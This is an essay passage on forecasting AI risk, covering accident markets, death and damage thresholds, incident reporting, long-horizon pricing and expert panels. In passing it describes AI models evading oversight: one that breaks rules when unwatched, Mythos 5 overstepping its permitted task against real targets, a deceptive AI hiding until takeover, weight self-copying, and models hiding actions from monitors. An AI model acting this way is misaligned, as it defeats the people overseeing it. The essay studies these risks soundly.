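Multiplying the two probabilities also works only if the second is estimated for cases in which the first event has happened. An AI model that breaks rules mainly when it thinks nobody is watching will do so where monitoring is weakest, so monitors will miss a larger share of its actions than the 5% in the tests. Risk modellers can represent such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others, but this requires even more estimates from experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates of this kind. It adds that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most ways a system might fail, while general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Adding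 up the scenarios in a risk model will therefore understate the risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI with which to check their models.

Developers' own assessments still rely heavily on verbal ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds a chain of claims about misalignment and rates them with terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic then raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in September because of disclosures about incidents, and kept that rating for Mythos 5.2 in November.

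Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with most of Anthropic's recent risk decisions but calls the ratings "a function of vibes" and asks what score on the biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. A company could answer this kind of question before each release by writing down which sandbox rate would change its rating, and why. Staff could then forecast whether the model will cross that cutoff, and managers would find it harder to move the cutoff after seeing the result.

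## Questions about AI accidents and their death tolls

Accident questions resolve on actual harm, so nobody has to estimate how much damage a test score implies. Unlike extinction, most accidents also leave people alive to resolve the question. One long-running Metaculus question asks whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage (in 2021 dollars) before 2032. In November 2025, forecasters put the probability at 80%. They put the probability of a version requiring 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage at 40%, up from 25% about a year earlier.

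### What counts as a malfunction

For a disaster to count under the Metaculus rules, an AI system must have behaved unexpectedly. The disaster doesn't count if a person ordered the AI to cause it, or if it was caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. The negligence rule could exclude many disasters, because investigators can nearly always find someone who should have checked the system. If a hospital's AI recommends fatal doses for a month, readers will disagree about whether the cause was a malfunction or poor supervision, and the site's administrators will have to decide.

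*What could small scale disasters from AI look like* discusses an early draft of a question that said only "precipitated by AI". A commenter raised the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software called MCAS pushed their noses down. MCAS wasn't AI, but a future system like it might have an AI component. The commenter wanted the question to separate cases where the AI proved untrustworthy from cases where it worked reasonably well inside a badly designed system. Only the first kind of case would help us much in judging the danger from more capable models.

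Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses different rules. The AI must be "sufficiently advanced", which excludes ordinary software bugs and simple tools such as speech recognition, and the harm must be something that wouldn't have happened without it. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI only helps with research. The creator also said an accident would clearly count if people had skipped checks their contract required. The Metaculus rule would probably exclude such an accident, so the two questions could resolve differently on the same event.

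A trader asked about the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers. The question's creator was reluctant to blame AI for such a bug if a person had reviewed and submitted the code, even if ChatGPT had written it. That rule would exclude many AI-written bugs as long as people approve the code.

The creator planned to void the year in borderline cases. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 40% chance of only a borderline one and a 40% chance of neither. Voiding removes the borderline cases, so the trader should price Yes at 20/60, or 33%. A commenter suggested a partial payout for these cases instead. If they paid half, the right price would be 40%, and traders would still have a reason to forecast the cases most likely to cause arguments.

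Other questions rely on someone else's verdict. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* can be resolved by an official report or an article from a major news organisation. That should make it easy to resolve, but one credible article is enough even if experts dispute it. Very strict wording can make the standard too hard to meet. A trader on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* predicted that nothing would ever meet its standard of attribution, and that this would "say more about the resolver than the question".

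Some short-range questions have resolved without dispute. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked, in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, about disasters that people would widely attribute to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had the same deadline. Both resolved to no, and forecasters had given each a chance of about 1% or less. Those forecasts were good, but results like these do little to show which forecasters would recognise a real danger.

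### Deaths and dollars

Most accident questions can reach a yes through either deaths or money, so a great deal depends on how the two thresholds compare.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over five years. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level originally started at a loss of $10 billion, but the researchers raised it to $100 billion during pilot tests because estimates put existing damage above $10 billion a year. The estimate they cite covers cybercrime in general, so it doesn't show that AI accidents had already cost that much. The researchers also left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belonged to no level.

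An organiser should compare any dollar threshold with existing losses. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. If criminals start using AI for most of their fraud, a question about "$10 billion of losses involving AI" could resolve to yes without any rise in total crime.

Falls in share prices cause a similar problem. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers $100 million of damage in 2026 and stood at 25% in May. Its background section mentions a mistaken chatbot answer that cut a company's market value by $100 billion within hours, a thousand times the threshold. The rules count "economic harm from market disruptions", so only the requirement that the AI was out of control would exclude a similar case. The $1 billion market avoids this problem by excluding most falls in share prices.

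In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

| Source | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
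| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

On the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, an accident would usually reach the money threshold long before it killed a million people, whereas in the Forecasting Research Institute's question it would usually reach the death threshold first.

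The institute's experts thought that if a major event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of an event by 2050 gives about 16% for an event by 2031. Any accident that kills 100 people also passes the 50-death threshold, so someone who accepts the 16% can give at most 16% to an accident that kills 100 people over the same period. Most of the 80% on Metaculus would then have to come from accidents that cost over $1 billion and kill few people or none. The two groups of forecasters may disagree, but the 80% is a poor guide to the chance of a deadly accident.

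### A ladder of thresholds

Manifold user Scrooge McDuck created sets of markets on the same kind of disaster at increasing death tolls. One of these markets is *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* It resolves YES only if the AI is the main cause and did something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. Correctly following an authorised person's orders doesn't count. Deaths over several months count together if the same fault caused them.

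The table gives the prices from April 2025, when the 10-million market had nine traders.

| Deaths, at least | Price | Share of the price one step down |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | |
| 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

Asking the same question at several death tolls makes it possible to check whether the prices are consistent. Every disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the price of the 10,000-death question should never be higher than the price of the 1,000-death question.

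An earlier ladder, with a 2029 deadline, failed this check. At one point traders put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at 55% and the chance of at least 10,000 at 56%. Someone could have bought Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 and No on 10,000 for 44, a total of 99. The pair would pay 200 if the worst disaster killed at least 1,000 people but fewer than 10,000, and 100 otherwise. But a guaranteed profit of 1 in play money, payable in 2029, attracts few people, and each market had fewer than 15 traders.

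An organiser can prevent such contradictions by asking for one set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* does this with six bands for the harm AI causes within three days. The chance of passing a threshold is the sum of the probabilities for the bands above it, so a higher threshold can't have a higher chance. The market had only three traders, and its probabilities were 64% for the lowest band and 5% for the highest, which starts at 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. It also displayed an average of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, nearly all of which comes from the 5% on the highest band.

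### Extrapolating to catastrophe

Wars, epidemics and many other disasters get rarer by a fairly steady factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. This pattern, called a power law, suggests a way to estimate the frequency of catastrophes from the frequency of smaller accidents.

Suppose that over several years 50 AI accidents kill at least ten people each, and five of those kill at least 100. Each tenfold increase makes accidents ten times rarer. It takes about 7.9 such increases to get from ten deaths to 800 million, roughly 10% of humanity, so the expected number of accidents that large in the same period is

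50 × 0.1^7.9 ≈ 0.0000006,

or about one chance in 1.6 million. But five out of 50 is a small sample. The true share could easily lie anywhere from 3.3% to 21.8%, and those figures give chances of about one in ten billion and one in 3,400. Ordinary sampling error alone changes the answer by a factor of about three million, even if the power law holds all the way up.

Prices on the 2040 ladder clearly don't fit a model in which accidents happen independently and become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Under that model, a 78% chance of 100 deaths would imply a 14% chance of 1,000 and a 1.5% chance of 10,000. The market prices were 60% and 36%. Between 100,000 and 100 million deaths, the price fell only from 29% to 16%. That would make sense if traders fear a separate kind of event, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, which would probably kill many people if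 it happened. The sharp drop at a billion may partly reflect doubts that Manifold would still exist to pay out.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, used both ways of thinking to estimate the chance of a much deadlier AI disaster. One comment starts from Metaculus forecasts, including the 25% chance of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Another multiplies a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years by a 70% chance that it would kill a million people, which gives 28%. The group's estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

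### Would small accidents come first?

Using accidents to forecast an AI takeover assumes that the two share causes, and some evidence suggests they could. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted task and acted against real targets, and the safeguards didn't stop it. A takeover might involve the same two failures. If companies gradually give AI systems more responsibility, such failures should do more damage over time, and small disasters would give people some warning of large ones.

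Most of the accidents that forecasters expect are less relevant to whether humans can keep control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A power cut caused by faulty AI-written code could kill 100 people without showing that any model would resist human control.

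A capable system that wanted control would also have a reason to avoid causing small accidents until it could take control. Commenting on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky wrote that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. A commenter on the early Metaculus draft expected that by the time a deceptive AI did $1 billion of damage, it would be too late to learn from it. If they are right, there may be no accidents of intermediate size before the catastrophe.

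Traders in another Manifold market gave an 87% chance that AI would kill 100 people more than a year before it killed a billion. Only five people had traded, and the market can resolve only after a billion deaths, so the price reflects little more than those traders' opinions.

Even if the causes are the same, a common accident can't be strong evidence of a coming catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, a yes can multiply someone's estimate of catastrophe by at most one divided by the probability they gave to a yes. A person who gave the Metaculus accident an 80% chance could therefore raise a 10% estimate to at most 12.5%. An accident with a 36% chance could raise it to about 28%, but only if a catastrophe would almost certainly come after such an accident rather than without one.

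Some of the institute's forecasters expected early disasters to lead to rules that would prevent larger disasters. McCaslin and colleagues allowed for this by also requiring an ineffective response in their question about a million deaths. The superforecasters gave that combination a 6% chance. If it happened, they would have multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 23 on average, though that average again depends heavily on one person.

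### Who records the accidents

The loss-of-control market lists the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker among its resolution sources. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that such databases contain only incidents that people have made public or reported voluntarily. It also warns that they can put two car crashes with quite different causes in the same category, which is a serious weakness for anyone studying whether small accidents share causes with large ones.

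*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. A record exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The incident fits the database's definition.

Losses compound from one stage to the next. If dramatic accidents have a 95% chance of passing each stage and quiet ones have a 60% chance, about 74% of the dramatic accidents reach the database, but fewer than 5% of the quiet ones do. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain about sixteen dramatic accidents for every quiet one.

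Studies that use these databases acknowledge the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, says that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says that relying on the media leads databases to overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A developer could therefore appear in more incidents simply because journalists cover it more.

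Reporting laws could make resolving these questions less dependent on journalists. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that copied its own weights without hurting anyone might not qualify, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Individual reports are confidential, but the law provides for anonymised summaries from 2027, which might resolve a question about the whole industry but not one about a single company.

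The EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later. A draft of the accompanying code of practice listed the chain of events and the root cause among the details companies should report. Such reports would be much more useful than a death toll for judging whether an accident resembles an early stage of something worse. But they go to the authorities, so whoever resolves a forecasting question needs another way to learn what they contain.

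### When better detection looks like more harm

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Public attention can also increase the number of reports, which may fall again once AI failures seem too ordinary to make the news.

A forecasting question about the number of recorded software flaws would mostly measure how hard people were looking for them, while one about exploited flaws would come closer to measuring harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for the previous year. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Many of those flaws probably existed before AI tools found them, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous. But the share that attackers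 exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws still about doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

Delays in detection can cause a question to miss incidents. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). A question about incidents in July that resolved at the end of August would have missed it.

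Suppose the company takes an average of two months to discover an incident, and each undiscovered incident has the same chance of being discovered every day. At the end of a quarter, the company would know about only 48% of that quarter's incidents. Three months later it would know about 88%. An organiser who compares the latest quarter with earlier ones should allow the same time for discovery in each, or the latest will look safer than it was.

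A developer can also measure its monitors' detection rate directly by planting harmless violations in its logs. If the monitors find 12 out of 20, they catch about 60%, so 30 recorded violations suggest that about 50 occurred. Staff could forecast the corrected number, which shouldn't rise just because the monitoring improved. The correction works only if the planted violations are as hard to find as real ones, and a model that hides its actions would make the real ones harder to find.

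## Questions that take years to resolve

Questions about advanced AI can take decades to resolve. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Judges in the test exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

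### The rules of the bet

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the procedure:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, sit on a committee and choose a third member. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views, using an essay he wrote in 2002.
2. The committee picks three judges and three people for the computer to compete against. The judges must not know these people.
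3. Each judge chats with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
4. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitator would have only a somewhat better than even chance of meeting the last condition if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If its chance in each trial is 60%, its overall chance is 94% if it needs one pass, 65% if it needs two and 22% if it needs all three. The committee would have to set that number in the detailed procedures it writes.

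In 2014 the press reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), accepting the chatbot would have helped Kurzweil's side of the bet, but he found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet still appears to be open as of December 2026, with no official session on record.

Forecasters have disagreed about who will win. In October 2025, 525 people on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in answer to Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. That market resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so its traders also have to consider whether anyone will organise the test properly. They tie up play money until 2029, while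 Metaculus users stake nothing.

### How the wording has aged

The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether through brain implants or "the use of an external computer". By 2029 almost every potential judge will have used AI for years. The committee could sensibly read the clause as banning only AI help during the interviews. It could also rewrite the clause, but only if both men agree (or one is unavailable) and the clause proves inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

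The judges will have changed too. Few people in 2002 had talked to a fluent chatbot, but judges in 2029 will know how chatbots tend to write, so the same test may have become harder to pass.

A more serious problem is that the result is now less informative. Under the rules, a pass counts as evidence of human-level intelligence, but AI has since shown its ability without an imitation test by solving important open problems in mathematics. A very capable model could fail because it answers too quickly, shows too much knowledge or hasn't been trained to pose as a person, so a Kapor victory would do little to reassure someone worried about dangerous AI. The two men can't easily change the subject of their bet the way developers can replace an outdated benchmark.

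### What a dollar in ten years is worth

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if some event happens, and a trader believes the chance is 80%. The trader expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average. If savings earn 4% a year, 54 cents in a savings account would also grow to 80 cents in ten years, because 0.80/1.04¹⁰ = 0.54. The trader will therefore pay no more than 54 cents for the contract, even though they consider the event 80% likely.

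The trader won't necessarily bet against the event at a higher price, either. A No share has a 20% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 13.5 cents today, and it costs that little only when Yes costs at least 86.5 cents. When Yes costs between 54 and 86.5 cents, the trader does better to leave the money in savings.

Let *p* be the trader's probability of Yes and *D* the value today of a dollar paid at resolution. The trader buys Yes when its price is below *pD* and buys No when the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*. The table applies these thresholds to a trader who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10%.

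| Time to resolution | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 5 years | 8.2 cents | 26.0 cents |
| 10 years | 6.8 cents | 39.2 cents |

Even if every trader put the risk at 10%, the price in a ten-year market could stay at 30%, because none of them would gain by pushing it down. Most of the prices at which no trader would gain by moving the market are above 10%, because betting against an unlikely event ties up more money than betting on it.

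When a prediction market takes years to resolve, traders have the least incentive to correct small pricing errors. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when the true probability is 60%. The buyer expects a 20% return. That is excellent if the market resolves tomorrow, but over five years a bond paying 4% a year returns about 22% with much less risk.

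Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, found the effect in real prices. Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months a No share, which would pay $1 if he didn't, cost about 96 cents. That price makes more sense as a 4.2% return for locking up money for most of a year than as a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Among contracts that traders considered nearly certain, prices were too low relative to how often the contracts paid out, and the gap was larger when resolution was further away. Correcting for the return that traders seemed to demand removed 48% to 88% of that pattern.

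The interest traders lose while their money is tied up can't fully explain why prices stay too close to 50 cents. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found this pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket in every subject when resolution is far off. But it also estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out. A week's interest on 70 cents is less than a tenth of a cent.

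### Paying people for the wait

Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed for some long-dated markets in September 2025. If a site pays 3.25%, savings earn 4% and the price stays steady, the ten-year range in the table narrows to between 9.2 and 17.4 cents. Traders who would otherwise buy shares, which have historically returned about 10% a year, still have a reason to avoid long-dated markets.

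Maresca tested interest in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. The true probability was always 5% or 95%, and the traders received equally good evidence whether the market resolved in four days or two years.

| | Average price error | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
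| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

Paying interest removed most of the extra error, but that error was small to begin with. An earlier study of real markets found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points when resolution was more than 100 days away. Maresca suggests that some of that bias reflected real uncertainty about distant events, which the simulation excluded. The effect on participation may matter more, since a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate. We can't learn much from the simulation about ten-year questions, where traders also have to worry about whether the site will survive.

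Another remedy is to hold the stakes in an index fund, so that a winning contract pays one share of the fund instead of $1. People who would have held the fund anyway then lose nothing by waiting. This works well for subjects unrelated to the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably make shares crash. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a fund share will be worth $50 if it happens and $200 if it doesn't. A contract that pays one share after a catastrophe is worth 0.1 × $50 = $5 on average, while a share is worth $185 on average. The contract should therefore trade at 5/185 of a share, and someone who read that price as a probability would put the chance of catastrophe at 2.7% instead of 10%.

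Polymarket can also release some of the money early in some markets with several possible outcomes. If exactly one of A, B and C will happen, someone who holds No on both A and B will receive at least $1, and a second dollar if the answer is C. Polymarket lets them exchange the pair immediately for $1 and a Yes share in C, so only the uncertain part has to wait. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts in these markets traded closer to $1. An organiser could use the same arrangement for a question that divides possible harm into bands.

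Traders can resell their shares instead of waiting for the answer, but the next buyer then has to wait, so the price still depends on how much time is left. The trader in the table would pay at most 6.8 cents for Yes ten years before resolution and 9.6 cents one year before, even without any news. Someone looking at a price chart could mistake that rise for growing alarm.

A company that collects forecasts from its staff also has reason to reward them early, because many employees will have left before a ten-year question resolves. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes scoring distant forecasts at regular intervals, much as futures traders settle their gains and losses every day. Forecasts would be scored against a temporary answer based on early indicators and later forecasters' beliefs. For a question about 2036, the organiser could score this year's forecasts against next year's consensus, repeat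 this each year, and score the last forecasts against the actual result. As with reciprocal scoring, this rewards honesty only if people expect the later groups to forecast well.

That condition may fail for AI. An employee who rightly expects fast progress could lose points for years to colleagues who take longer to notice it. Adding questions that resolve on real events along the way would reward that employee sooner. Also, if the answer to an extinction question is yes, nobody can score the last forecasts in the chain.

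### Tests that never happen

Forecasters can also wait years and get no answer. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) applied only if someone held such a test by April 2023. The 162 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 55%, and Metaculus annulled the question. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, relied on the organisers of a Turing-test contest to keep running it and awarding that medal, and it resolved as "ambiguous".

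The rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet reduce this risk by providing for a final session in 2029 and letting the foundation fill empty seats on the committee. Questions about the bet still need a plan in case the foundation disappears. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* provides for "an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists", and allows ambiguous cases to be decided by a consensus of the site's moderators or voided. Several fallbacks are sensible, but the clause doesn't specify who decides whether another test is equivalent, or when the moderators should void the question instead of answering it. An organiser should settle both points before anyone bets.

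Manifold's *AGI When?* asks when an AI system will exist that is "capable of passing" a test, so the question can be resolved even if nobody holds the test. In that case, someone has to judge whether a system would have passed.

### One person's verdict

A named judge can answer questions that no dataset settles. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* came from a disagreement between Yudkowsky, who gave this more than a 16% chance by the end of 2025, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave it less than 8%. Under the rules, it resolves to yes if either of them acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Yudkowsky's side gains from a yes, so it would have been safer to require Christiano's agreement. This weakness mattered little here because the Olympiad has clear public results, but it would matter much more in a question about whether an AI system was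 "deceptive".

The 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists shows how much a forecast can depend on the judge's standards. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median was 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100. When the organisers later asked about AGI directly, with a demanding definition, the superforecasters' median was only 13% for 2070. Anyone who gave both answers must have expected Bostrom to affirm AGI for a system that fell short of that definition. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so a question with that deadline also needs a successor to him as judge.

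Appointing an AI judge may not solve the problem of succession. The creator of Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* plans to ask three leading AI systems whether researchers and AIs have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. The market becomes void if there is no AGI by 2050. The AI judges may not be impartial about their own safety, and traders can't study their records today because they don't exist yet.

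### Panels as judges

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to decide questions that have no other resolution source. A council can replace members who leave, and one eccentric member can't decide the answer. If each of seven members has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But experts who read the same papers and talk to each other often make the same mistakes.

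The Forecasting Research Institute publicly launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts. In one question, members forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the panel also judges the outcome. The definition requires a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard shouldn't rise as people start working with better AI.

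In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement. The median year, if it happens, is 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 50%), which is easy to miss in a headline about AGI "by 2050".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so somebody would have to continue or recreate it to get an answer in 2050. The choice of new members could decide a close vote. People could also confuse forecasters' own beliefs with their predictions of what the panel will say. The institute corrected its launch report after readers found that it had misreported a question framed as a prediction of the panel's later view.

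### A record built from milestones

LEAP is most useful because it repeatedly surveys the same people and includes questions that resolve soon. In the latest published wave, from April and May 2026, it repeated a question rating AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change of membership can't explain these increases, though it might explain the differences between the two biology surveys.

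Forecasters in the same wave predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

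Other forecasts greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a LEAP panelist, describes predicting that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In September 2026, according to Todd, AI appeared to have solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In the summer, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve any of these problems in 2026.

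Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved questions needed to check this, and recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. It is hard to see an alternative, since forecasters can't build a track record on AGI or catastrophe before either happens. If milestones keep arriving earlier than a panel predicted, the panel can at least move its remaining dates earlier.

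As in the 2022 tournament, though, these misses mostly concern how fast AI improves, and they are weak evidence of how dangerous it will be. Milestones may not settle when advanced AI will arrive either, because people mean different things by the term. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

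### How quickly accuracy falls

Forecasts get less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but most of the evidence covers horizons of months. Gebele and Matthes studied markets in which one side had stayed at 90% or more for a week without a large reversal later. The average squared error was 0.032 in the last month before settlement and 0.107 more than six months before. Correcting for locked-up money reduced the longer-range error by only 0.6%, so most of that error probably came from real uncertainty. Paying interest on locked-up money can therefore remove a bias from prices, but it doesn't make distant events easier to foresee.

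EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions with horizons from hours to years. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. Good calibration doesn't show that forecasters can predict far ahead, because someone who always forecasts an event's historical average rate will also be well calibrated.

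Evidence on how accurate forecasts are over decades is rare. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, which made them easier to predict. AI abilities have changed so fast that some results panelists expected years later arrived within months of their forecasts, so accuracy over ten years probably falls faster for AI than it did for borders or nuclear weapons.

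## A question set for staff deciding whether to release a model

Companies have asked their staff to forecast events weeks or months away since the 1990s, but most soon stopped. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reviewed these efforts for Upstart, a lending company that uses AI. The forecasts were often good. A market at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the company's planning tools suggested it could still be met. In a study of three other firms, market forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than expert forecasts.

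The companies' prediction markets closed even though their forecasts were good. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended along with the academic collaboration that produced it, and an early one at Google ended after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon prediction markets than they are about why, but they think the difficulty of writing useful questions is part of the reason.

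A useful question concerns something that employees know about, that managers are unsure how to handle, and that can be defined precisely. Few subjects meet all three conditions. Employees know when a project is running late, for example, but managers may respond the same way whatever the forecast is. Questions about outside events attract more forecasters but help the company less. In Asterisk (2026), the creator of Google's current internal market describes filling it with entertaining questions to attract users, as Google had done with its 2005 market. Conditional questions on Metaculus are closer to what a manager needs, but according to the same essay, they have not caught on with the people who were supposed to use the answers.

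Staff time is a further cost. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, that question costs $1,000 to $40,000 in staff time. Markets also reward people for watching the price all day, whereas people in a scored poll lose little by updating only every week or two.

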